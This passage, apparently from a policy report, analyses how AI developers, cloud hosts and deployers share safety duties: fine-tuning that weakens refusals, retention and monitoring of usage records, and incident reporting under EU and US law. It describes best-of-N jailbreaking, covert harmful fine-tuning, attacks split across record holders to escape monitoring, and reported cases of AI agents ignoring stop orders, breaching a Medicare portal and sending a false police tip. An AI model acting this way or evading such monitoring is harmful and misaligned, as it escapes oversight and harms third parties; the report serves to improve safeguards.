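Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards, sometimes unintentionally. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a study in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets made models less safe, both when the weights were public and when the researchers could reach the model only through the developer's service. In another study it cites, researchers covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through such a service so that it would act on harmful instructions. GPT-4 is old, and developers have since worked on stronger safeguards, but the notes company still could not assume that training on clinical notes had left the model's refusals intact.

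Modification can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues describe research by Davidson and colleagues on techniques that improve a model after its main training. Most of the techniques improved test performance more than training with five times as much computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

Those numbers fit badly with the European Commission's test for when a modifier takes on a developer's duties. According to the FAQ, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original training took 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the Act presumes systemic risk, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning that used 1% of the original compute, or 10²³ operations, would fall far below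 the threshold even if it greatly improved the model or removed its refusals.

The Commission chose a high threshold so that most companies could adapt models without taking on these duties. It expects few current modifications to reach the threshold, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. Compute is a way of estimating whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The law firm Freshfields explains that a modifier who does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it uses a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. A company above the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data. The guidelines are not legally binding and each case needs its own assessment, so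 a modification that uses little compute but has a large effect might still count.

Williams and colleagues consider three ways to deal with risky modifications. One is to regulate the companies that make them directly. An authority could then act against a modifier without waiting for the developer, and well-meaning companies would know what to check. But many companies modify models. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service alone, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Regulators would have trouble supervising so many companies, small firms might struggle with the costs, and a modifier may lack the access it needs to find or fix a problem.

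A government could instead require developers to reduce the risk from modifications. Developers could check who their customers are, restrict some kinds of fine-tuning, and leave a safety margin when they assess a model. This would keep the number of regulated companies small, and several developers already take some of these measures. However, developers might respond by banning useful modifications or monitoring customers more closely than the customers would like. Developers also cannot predict every modification, and many of these measures would be impractical once they have published the weights.

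Governments could also rely on voluntary guidance and existing liability law. That costs little, but companies can ignore guidance, and an injured person may find it hard to prove which company was careless. Williams and colleagues recommend guidance as a minimum, together with duties for developers. They would extend duties to modifiers only if harm continued, starting with companies that modify an already regulated model and either knowingly weaken its safeguards significantly or have other reasons to think they have created an unacceptable risk. Those companies would have to register, then show either that the risk had not risen too far or that they had dealt with it.

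The weak point is accidental damage to a model's safeguards. A company that fine-tunes a model on clinical notes may weaken them without knowing it, and will have no reason to suspect a problem unless it looks for one. A simple precaution would be to run the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and compare the refusals. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers provide or recommend tests for modified models, which would make this check affordable for a small company. They also acknowledge that verified cases of harm from modified models are "surprisingly scarce", perhaps partly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. That scarcity is a reason to begin with an inexpensive check before considering anything like a licence.

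### When the developer changes the model

The Commission's compute threshold does not apply to a developer's changes to its own model. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), further development by the original developer, including fine-tuning, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The developer's safety duties continue, however. Under the code's safety chapter, if a deliberate change materially undermines the developer's case that the risks are acceptable, the developer must complete a full new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update its documentation for new versions.

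These duties concern severe risks, and most updates that matter to a hospital would not trigger a new assessment. OpenAI's policy in 2025 had a similar limit. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's safeguards process for severe harms focused on releases with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing report did not cover. A version that wrote shorter summaries, and so left out more allergies, would not come close to such a threshold, and the developer might even regard the shorter summaries as an improvement.

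The deployer should therefore have to retest its product after an update, in proportion to the harm a failure could cause. For the notes tool, this could mean keeping several hundred old notes with checked summaries and running each new version on them. A company that uses a model to suggest names for office meeting rooms could skip this. Changes to the safeguards can also make retesting necessary, even when the model stays the same, since a stricter classifier might start blocking notes about overdoses. The Frontier Model Forum points out that probes, which monitor a model's internal activity, generally need retraining for each new version. A deployer or host that uses a probe on an open model would have to retrain and retest it.

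The deployer can validate a new version before switching to it only if the developer gives notice and keeps the old version running in the meantime. Staying on a fixed version while newer ones are available is called *version pinning*. The code's transparency chapter requires updated documentation but sets no notice period for deployers. Anthropic's listed dates for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 are 83 and then 70 days apart, so a hospital that took three months to validate each version would still be testing one when the next came out.

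If a deployer could never switch to an updated model before finishing its retest, users would stay on the vulnerable version throughout testing, even when the update fixes a serious jailbreak. Drug companies face a milder form of this problem when they change how they make a medicine, because the licensee rarely has to choose between an untested product and one with a known safety flaw. A contract between developer and deployer could have the deployer install urgent safety fixes at once and test them afterwards, but test ordinary updates before installing them.

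### When two companies decide together

Microsoft and OpenAI tried to share the release decision. In its response to the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described a joint Deployment Safety Board whose processes the companies had established in 2021. They defined capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its deployment in a downstream product. Microsoft reported that the companies had used the process for several frontier models, including GPT-4.

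One reported case suggests the board could not always stop a launch. In February 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered Microsoft's new Bing chatbot months before it professed love for a New York Times columnist. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models" (*Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*).

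Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing* summarises a later New Yorker investigation that gave a different account. Microsoft had reportedly tested GPT-4 on users in India without the joint board's clearance, even though OpenAI had advised against it. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's own board, learned of it informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed it after the investigation appeared. The claim that Microsoft bypassed the joint board still rests on the New Yorker's reporting.

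Microsoft could go ahead because it had both the model and a product to put it in. The board's authority came from an agreement between the companies, and breaking it did not stop the software from running. A drug licensee that wanted to sell early would normally also need authorisation from a regulator, which its partner could not grant or waive. Even within Microsoft, only a few teams could see OpenAI's code and model weights, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Lokmat Times, so most product teams depended on others to tell them about the model's faults.

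It is unclear whether the joint board still reviews releases, or what the two companies have agreed in its place. Whatever the companies have agreed, EU law now requires OpenAI, as the provider of a model with systemic risk, to evaluate that model, and the Commission can fine OpenAI if it doesn't. But these duties apply only if a model is available in the EU, so they would probably not cover a test confined to users in India.

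## Who keeps and reviews the records of how a model is used

Some people will find ways to misuse a model after release, however well companies test it beforehand. To catch them, someone has to keep and review records of prompts and outputs, which many deployers would prefer nobody did. Anthropic, Amazon and OpenAI all introduced new arrangements for this in 2026, and they chose different companies to hold the records.

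### Misuse that shows only across many requests

A safety classifier that checks each request separately can stop a plainly dangerous one, but it does less well against an attacker who keeps trying. In *best-of-N jailbreaking*, as Anthropic describes it, the attacker tries hundreds of slightly different wordings of the same prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. If each variation has an independent 0.5% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. The safeguards miss the successful attempt, but anyone who had kept a record of the hundreds of near-identical failures would easily notice them.

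In other attacks, no single request looks wrong. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A request to check whether a password works on a server is routine for a company's own security staff, but it looks suspicious when the same user makes it about 50 companies.

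Thieves can also steal a legitimate customer's access keys. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary individually, so a monitor has to detect a change from the customer's usual behaviour. An AI agent can cause similar trouble without an attacker. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after its user tells it to stop.

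A company that sees requests one at a time cannot find these patterns, and the developer does not see requests on Bedrock. Nobody can find the patterns under strict zero data retention, because no evidence remains after each answer.

### Why deployers want zero data retention

The notes company handles patients' records, and the law limits whom it can share them with. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* quotes a Bedrock customer with health data who had the necessary agreement with AWS but would need another with Anthropic if Anthropic started to receive the data. A European company would also have to list Anthropic as a sub-processor (a supplier that handles personal data on another supplier's behalf) and check its legal basis for each use.

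According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many companies work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. A drug company that used Claude to prepare its case reports would therefore have a confidentiality problem if Anthropic's staff could read them. Customers also told Anthropic that having another company store their data meant notifying all their own customers and rewriting contracts.

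Some deployers want to protect trade secrets or other private material. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed the questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. Stored data can also leak, or a court can demand it. After the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, for example, a court order made the company keep conversations that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never kept their data.

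### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models on June 9, 2026, the day it released Fable 5. The rule covers every platform, including other companies' clouds, and now applies to versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Customers with zero data retention had to turn retention on before they could use these models, but could keep their existing settings for older models.

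Automated systems scan the retained data and flag some conversations. Where Anthropic holds the data, a small group of approved employees can read the flagged conversations, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the rest of the data after 30 days unless the law requires it to be kept. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* adds that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years under its general policy.

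This rule is the closest public counterpart in AI to a clause in the safety data exchange agreements that drug companies sign with their partners. It specifies which records a company must keep and for how long, and it applies to the cloud host as well as the developer. But drug companies negotiate these agreements with their partners, whereas Anthropic set this rule itself as a condition of supply. The drug agreements also set deadlines for exchanging cases, while Anthropic's public policy sets no deadline for telling a partner about misuse.

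Some customers objected immediately. Reuters, citing The Verge, reported on June 10 that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the retention requirements. Microsoft was concerned about customer data and confidential information. At the time, it was offering the model to its own customers through Foundry. InfoQ quotes a German user who called the rule a "deal breaker" and expected many other European companies to agree.

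These reports do not show how many customers Anthropic lost, but the company predicted in an August risk report, quoted in *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule. It also warned that the rule could hurt its business if competitors did not adopt something similar. OpenAI publicly recommitted to zero data retention that month, and in September Anthropic offered eligible customers a temporary exemption.

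### How the arrangement on Amazon Bedrock changed

A Bedrock customer chooses how much retention to permit, either for a whole account in one region or for a single project. AWS ranks the four settings from strictest to most permissive:

| Setting | What the customer permits |
|---|---|
| `none` | Nobody stores prompts or outputs. |
| `default` | AWS may store them if the model's own policy requires it. The developer does not receive them. |
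| `aws_review` | AWS may store them and have its staff read them. The developer does not receive them. |
| `provider_data_share` | AWS may also pass them to the developer. AWS now calls this setting "legacy" and shares nothing under it. |

Each model has a minimum setting, and Bedrock rejects requests from customers whose setting is lower. If the notes company chose `none`, it could not use Fable 5.2. If it chose `aws_review`, AWS could keep and read what the company sent to Fable 5.2, but would still keep nothing the company sent to Opus 4.8, which does not require retention.

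When Fable 5 came out in June, AWS customers could use it only if they opted in to a new setting, `provider_data_share`. AWS told them that once they did, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". With earlier models, prompts and outputs had stayed inside that boundary. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher quoted by InfoQ, argued that Bedrock's whole value had been its neutral position between companies and model developers. He also worried that US authorities could demand data held by Anthropic, although Amazon is an American company too. According to InfoQ, the setting went live at the same minute as the model, without advance notice to customers' security teams.

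AWS changed its policy over the summer. On July 5, Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* still used `provider_data_share` to reach the model. On September 2, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), AWS deleted the sentence in its service terms about transferring customers' content to Anthropic to detect abuse. Customers still had to opt in to abuse detection. By October, AWS required only `aws_review` for Fable and did the human review itself.

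The text from late November keeps this arrangement and extends it to Fable 5.2. AWS states that it does not share content with model developers "today", so it could resume sharing later. Customers who chose `provider_data_share` in June can leave it on, because it also satisfies the new requirement. But that setting gives broader permission, so customers who object to sharing would do better to switch to `aws_review`, as AWS recommends.

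Under the current rules, AWS runs automated checks on all retained Fable traffic and may have people review what those checks flag. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS retains only traffic that a classifier has already flagged. Retaining less is better for privacy, but it would miss an attack in which each request looks harmless enough to avoid the classifier.

Anthropic still requires human review on Bedrock, but AWS interprets the evidence. A drug company can similarly delegate the assessment of a case, but it normally receives the case too and can check the assessment. Without the prompts and outputs, Anthropic would struggle to judge whether AWS had missed something.

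### Records that the customer keeps

On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers store the records in their own cloud accounts and encrypt them with their own keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create an alert, which Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The customer's security team collects the alert and investigates.

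According to Pogorelec, the alert contains no prompts or responses, and neither Anthropic's nor the cloud company's staff can read the stored conversations. On Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring, and the data never leave its environment. A bank that gets Claude directly from Anthropic relies on Anthropic's monitoring instead.

Anthropic developed EFS with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. These companies already have security teams that can handle alerts, but a small notes company may have no one to do this. If it sent a million requests a month and the monitoring wrongly flagged one in 10,000, someone would have to check 100 false alarms a month.

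EFS entered public beta in late November for customers who use Claude through Anthropic, AWS or Google, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention. On Bedrock, this exemption lasts until December 31, 2026. According to Anthropic, the exemption covers customers' internal business applications, and companies that build products on Claude need separate terms to extend it to their customers, so the notes company would need such terms to offer it to hospitals.

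Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check exempt customers' requests, but nobody keeps the records that would reveal a longer pattern. For up to four months, Anthropic has therefore accepted the weakness that led it to require retention. The exemption is easier to defend for a large bank, which is unlikely to attack anyone itself, but thieves may steal the bank's access keys, and Anthropic cites stolen keys as one case that justifies keeping records.

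OpenAI previewed its own system, Private Safety Processing, on August 19. According to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an account by the consultancy Convective based partly on OpenAI's implementation guide, OpenAI began offering the system to customers in phases on September 22. The system encrypts an interaction and writes it to the customer's own storage when a classifier refers it or a sampling rule selects it. The record stays there for 30 days, and the customer must not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index showing where the record is, but no copy of it.

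If the system finds likely misuse, OpenAI learns its category and severity and can use that to decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and can send OpenAI the underlying text to appeal or help with an investigation. OpenAI makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it keeps for staff to review because the law requires it to report them.

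The sampling rule affects whether the stored records can reveal an attack. Suppose an attack consists of 100 requests, none of which the classifier flags, and the rule selects 2% of unflagged traffic. The customer would then store about two of the requests, probably too few to show what the attacker was doing. A higher rate would help, but the customer would have to store more confidential material.

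Both companies promise that their employees cannot see customers' content. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that software still has to unlock and read the content to scan it, and that neither company had published an independent audit of its design when the new arrangements were announced, so early customers had to take much of this on trust.

### Which company should do the reviewing

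The four arrangements differ in how much traffic the monitoring can compare and in who hears about a problem:

| Arrangement | Traffic it can compare | Who learns of a finding | Who could conceal it | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reviews (Anthropic's 30-day rule for direct customers) | All retained traffic that the developer serves | Developer | Developer | The developer holds the content, and its staff may read flagged parts |
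| Host reviews (Fable on Bedrock) | All retained traffic on that host | Host | Host | The host holds the content, and its staff may read flagged parts |
| Customer reviews (EFS) | At least the customer's own traffic | Customer | Customer | Outside software reads the content, but outside staff do not |
| Customer holds the content and the developer gets an alert (Private Safety Processing) | At least the customer's own flagged and sampled traffic | Customer, with a brief signal to the developer | Customer can withhold the details | As with EFS |

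A developer or host can connect events across customers. If an attacker uses keys stolen from three companies on Bedrock, AWS could notice the same method in all three accounts, while each company would see only the activity in its own account. But AWS could not see the attacker's requests on Google's cloud. Neither Anthropic's announcement of EFS nor OpenAI's preview explains whether the new monitoring can compare records that different customers hold.

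Customers are better than AWS at judging what an alert means. If someone uses a bank's account to request code that breaks into a database, that person may be a criminal or an employee paid to test the bank's defences. The bank can find out by asking the employee, while AWS would have to write to the bank and wait for an answer.

Every reviewer also has some reason to keep quiet. A developer may not want to publicise a jailbreak that defeated its safeguards, and a host loses revenue if it suspends a large customer. Under EFS, an alert may concern the customer's own employee or an agent the customer set up badly. If the customer is the attacker, it learns from the alert that it has been detected. Anthropic limits EFS to eligible organisations, which should exclude most attackers, but an eligible customer may still keep quiet to avoid embarrassment.

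Private Safety Processing makes it harder for a customer to conceal an incident, because OpenAI knows that something happened even if the customer says nothing. But an alert's category and severity are not enough to repair a safeguard. If OpenAI learns only that a customer had a serious cyber alert, it cannot tell which wording got past the model's refusals unless the customer agrees to share the text.

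None of these systems checks for ordinary mistakes, such as the penicillin allergy missing from a summary. Retained records could still help the notes company investigate a complaint, but not if they are deleted after 30 days and the doctor complains after six weeks. The company would need to keep its own copies for longer, under whatever rules apply to the hospital's data.

### Whether anyone has to pass a finding back

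Companies that partner on a drug combine their case reports in one global safety database, but nobody has an equivalent for Fable. Anthropic holds the usage records for some customers, AWS and Google hold those for their own platforms, and customers who use EFS with their own storage hold theirs. An attacker who splits the work across several of these record holders leaves only part of the evidence with each.

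Developers and their customers need not put everyone's prompts in one place. Drug partners build their database without sending each other patients' complete medical records. Prompts and outputs are more like those records, whereas a Safety Case is more like a report of one patient's reaction. Since a Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, a customer could probably send it to the developer without breaking its promises of confidentiality. It would have to include the model version, the active safeguards and how the user got past them, because without these details it would be as little use as telling a drug company only that "a few patients" fell ill.

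The public terms do not require anyone to send such a report. Under EFS, the customer's staff decide what to do with an alert, and OpenAI lets the customer decide whether to share the details. AWS's public documentation does not commit it to telling Anthropic what its reviewers find. AWS promises not to share prompts and outputs, but it could still send a summary, and the two companies may have agreed to something like this in their private contract. A drug company in the EU that outsources safety work would have to settle this in the contract.

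## Who reports an incident, to whom and how fast

The law may require a company to report an incident even when its contract does not. Several AI laws now contain reporting duties, but nearly all of these duties require one company to report to a government. The laws contain much less about what the companies in the chain must tell each other.

### The duties in law

The main laws are the EU's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (usually called SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The table uses "provider" and "deployer" as the AI Act defines them, so the notes company is the provider and the hospital or clinic is the deployer.

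| Rule | Who reports | What counts | To whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer of a high-risk system | Serious incident | The system's provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the system |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | National authority where the incident occurred, or the AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | August 2, 2026, but with little effect yet |
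| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a model with systemic risk | Serious incident | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | As under Article 55 | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary, published July 2025 |
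| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | State office for frontier AI | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |

The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the EU AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems when it took effect in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), duties due to start in August 2026 now start in December 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, and in August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same two dates for the deployer's duty to report.

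The notes company probably has nothing to report under Article 73 until December 2027 at the earliest, because the article covers only high-risk systems and the Omnibus postponed the rules that define them. The amended text from the Council of the EU (2026) does not postpone Article 73 itself, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its starting date as August 2, 2026.

Even then, the high-risk rules will generally cover a product already on the market only if its design changes significantly, and it is unclear whether replacing one version of Claude with the next would count. Products intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

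The Omnibus did not delay the developer's own duty under Article 55, as the National Law Review points out. After a first report, the developer must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

The United States appears to have no general federal duty to report AI incidents. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues noted in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025) that Congress had yet to pass a bill containing one. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended building capacity to respond to incidents but did not require companies to report them. In December 2025, an executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress does not appear to have overridden California's or New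 York's.

### What counts as an incident

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

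The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a stay in hospital as serious harm to health. Its example of indirect harm is an AI system misreading a medical image, which leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. Harm does not count if it resulted from an unexpected error by the user. It would presumably count if a doctor reasonably relied on a faulty AI summary, but might not if the doctor ignored a clear warning.

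The Act requires reports only of serious incidents, so no one has to report a mistake that someone catches in time. Drug companies' safety databases are also biased towards actual harm, but a near miss can reveal a software fault just as well as an injury can.

*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the threshold for a serious incident as vague, and the first reports seem to support this. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that the Act may not have required OpenAI to file its report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety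 incidents in November.

California's definition is much narrower. SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A critical safety incident involves one of the following:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury
- a loss of control over a model that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
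- a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

New York's amended act closely follows California's. Neither law would require anyone to report a wrong dose in a medical summary, even if it killed the patient.

### Who has to tell the other companies

In a drug partnership, the companies must share cases early enough for each to meet its own reporting deadline. The AI Act requires only the first step of such an exchange. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a clinic that identifies a serious incident to immediately tell the notes company, which is the system's provider. The notes company then reports to the national authority under Article 73. Neither article requires the notes company to tell Anthropic, whose model may have caused the fault.

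Anthropic might still hear about the incident through the authorities. A national authority must immediately notify the European Commission of every serious incident, and the Commission's AI Office supervises model developers. An official who recognised the model could ask Anthropic about the incident, but the Act sets no deadline for asking. The code of practice also encourages developers to give downstream companies a way to report incidents to them, but it doesn't oblige the notes company to use it.

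A developer that learns of a fault has no clear duty to warn its other customers either. Article 53 requires it to keep its documentation up to date, which could reveal the fault, but only slowly. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a stronger duty in the amended Article 25. If a company adapts someone else's AI system for a high-risk use, the original provider must tell that company about known limitations and failure modes. The duty does not apply if the original provider clearly ruled out such uses, and it takes effect only when the other high-risk rules do.

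Another part of Article 25 is the AI Act's nearest equivalent to a safety data exchange agreement. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus adds fines for breaking this rule. Since the provider's duties include incident reporting, the agreement should cover what the notes company needs from its suppliers to investigate a case. The article does not clearly require information to go back to the developer. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts, and it could easily include a clause requiring this.

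EU cybersecurity law comes closer to filling this gap. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, makers of software and other digital products have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since September 11, 2026. According to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), they must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. National response teams in other countries where the product is available also receive the report. The act also requires manufacturers to inform affected users and, from December 2027, to report a vulnerability in a component to the component's maker. Together, these two duties would inform both the developer and its other customers, but they cover only security problems, so they would not apply to a summary with the wrong dose.

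### A wrong dose, from the clinic to the developer

Suppose a clinic in Germany uses the notes tool, which runs on Claude Fable 5.2 through Amazon Bedrock. A patient takes methotrexate, an arthritis drug, once a week. The tool's summary of her notes lists the dose as daily, and her doctor renews the prescription from the summary. Daily methotrexate can be fatal, and she is soon in hospital. On day 0 the clinic compares the summary with the original notes and finds the error.

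The table shows how the EU reporting deadlines would work if the high-risk rules already applied to the tool in full. The dates when each company passes on news of the incident are invented.

| Day | What happens | Which clock starts or ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The clinic finds the error | The clinic must tell the notes company immediately. The notes company's 15 days may start now. |
| 3 | The notes company hears from the clinic | The notes company's 15 days start now at the latest. |
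| 10 | The notes company reproduces the fault and writes to AWS | None. AWS has no reporting duty as a host. |
| 15 or 18 | The notes company's report is due | The Article 73 deadline ends. |
| 20 | AWS tells Anthropic, if it does so at all | Anthropic's 15 days under the code start. |
| 35 | Anthropic's report to the AI Office is due | The code's deadline ends. |

An unclear phrase in Article 73 gives the notes company two possible deadlines. The 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If the clinic's knowledge counts, the notes company has already lost three days when it hears, just as a drug company can lose time when its partner learns of a case first. But the phrase may refer only to cases in which the clinic reports to the authority itself because it cannot reach the provider.

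Anthropic may never learn of the error. The notes company could add an instruction to copy doses exactly, check that it works, and consider the matter closed. AWS could treat a report of the error as an ordinary support request, and Anthropic cannot see the traffic on Bedrock. Other companies that summarise medical notes with Fable 5.2 are even less likely to hear of the error, although their tools may make the same mistake.

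Evidence is also lost when reporting is slow. If the tool wrote the summary ten days before the clinic noticed the error, AWS's 30-day retention period would have run out by day 20, when AWS told Anthropic. Article 26 will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, but the clinic's logs may not include the instructions the notes company sent to the model.

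Article 73 also requires the notes company to inform the authorities before it alters the tool in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. The Commission's draft guidance gives software updates and configuration changes as possible examples. The company can file an incomplete report first and then fix the tool, so the rule need not leave patients at risk for long.

Suppose the companies' contracts include a five-day exchange clause, like the rule for US drug distributors. The notes company hears about the incident on day 3 and has to tell both AWS and Anthropic by day 8, even if it has not yet found the cause. Anthropic's report would then be due by day 23 instead of day 35. If Anthropic had another five days to warn other deployers, they would hear by day 13, whereas without the clause they might never hear.

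If the notes company had to report through AWS, and each had five days, Anthropic might not hear until day 13, so the company should report to AWS and Anthropic at the same time. The duty should begin when someone suspects that the model contributed to serious harm, because waiting for proof would have taken another week here. The clause could also cover near misses, which the AI Act leaves out. No clause would help if the clinic never noticed the error.

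All this assumes that Article 73 applies in full, which it may not. If the notes tool counts as a medical device, the article covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and the notes company must report harm to health under the EU's device rules, usually also within 15 days. If the tool is not a device, it may not be a high-risk system at all. In that case neither the clinic nor the notes company would have to report the wrong dose under the AI Act, and Anthropic would have to rely mainly on a contract to find out about it.

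### Two slow reports in 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government did not learn of the breach until September, at least two months later. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

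In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam. Anthropic described this and other unintended actions in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). According to Fortune and The Business Times, the police objected to Anthropic taking two months to detect and report the tip.

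Both incidents arose in the developers' own operations, so no partner delayed the news and no host controlled the developer's access to its records, but the reports were still late. Exchange clauses between companies are therefore not enough, because the developer also has to notice what its model has done. A legal deadline would not necessarily have helped, because a deadline that runs from when the company becomes aware of an incident starts two months late if the company takes two months to discover it.

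The cases provide little evidence of how quickly partners pass on incidents. Partners could be slower, because reports have to pass through more companies, or faster, because an injured patient's doctor is likely to complain. Two incidents that became public also can't show how long developers usually take.

They do expose another gap, for victims outside the supply chain. The Australian government and the Philadelphia police needed to be told what had happened. Neither incident appears to meet California's definition, and none of the rules in the first table requires a developer to notify an organisation whose website its agent has misused. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require this in some cases.

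### A public reporting system for AI

Gailmard and colleagues at Stanford University propose a government system for collecting reports of harm from AI. They reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems in health, transport and digital security, then compared the design of 11 systems. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that governments could build such a system gradually, without large new agencies or budgets.

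The system would start with a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour by a model and security breaches. Regular reviews would update the list as regulators learned more. The main developers would have to report these events. Downstream companies and users could voluntarily report them, along with less severe harms. Reports would go to existing agencies where possible, so the FDA would receive those about medical devices. Researchers and the public would have access to anonymised data.

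Gailmard and colleagues put the mandatory reporting duty on developers because developers understand their models best. But in the methotrexate case, the developer is the last to hear. Anthropic would have to report an event it might not know about, while the clinic and the notes company, which did know, would not have to. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary reporting systems miss many events.

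The FDA's system for medical devices, one of their own examples, suggests a better division. It requires reports from manufacturers, importers and the facilities that use the devices. A reporting system for AI could likewise require deployers to report in areas such as medicine, where mistakes can cause serious injury. A small company might only have to tell the developer, who would then assess the case and report it. This resembles the choice that US rules give drug distributors, and it would bring the case to the company with the most technical knowledge.

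### Objections to wider reporting

A broad duty to report could produce more reports than anyone can read. If companies using one model produced a million medical summaries a day, and one in 10,000 contained a wrong dose, that single type of error would produce 100 cases a day. Gailmard and colleagues argue that the list of incidents that must be reported should be narrow at first. The Commission's draft guidance likewise uses the word "serious" to limit what must be reported. With a narrow list, the regulator would not receive reports of most near misses, but deployers could still send the developer regular totals of minor errors, and report individual cases only when they caused serious harm or nearly did.

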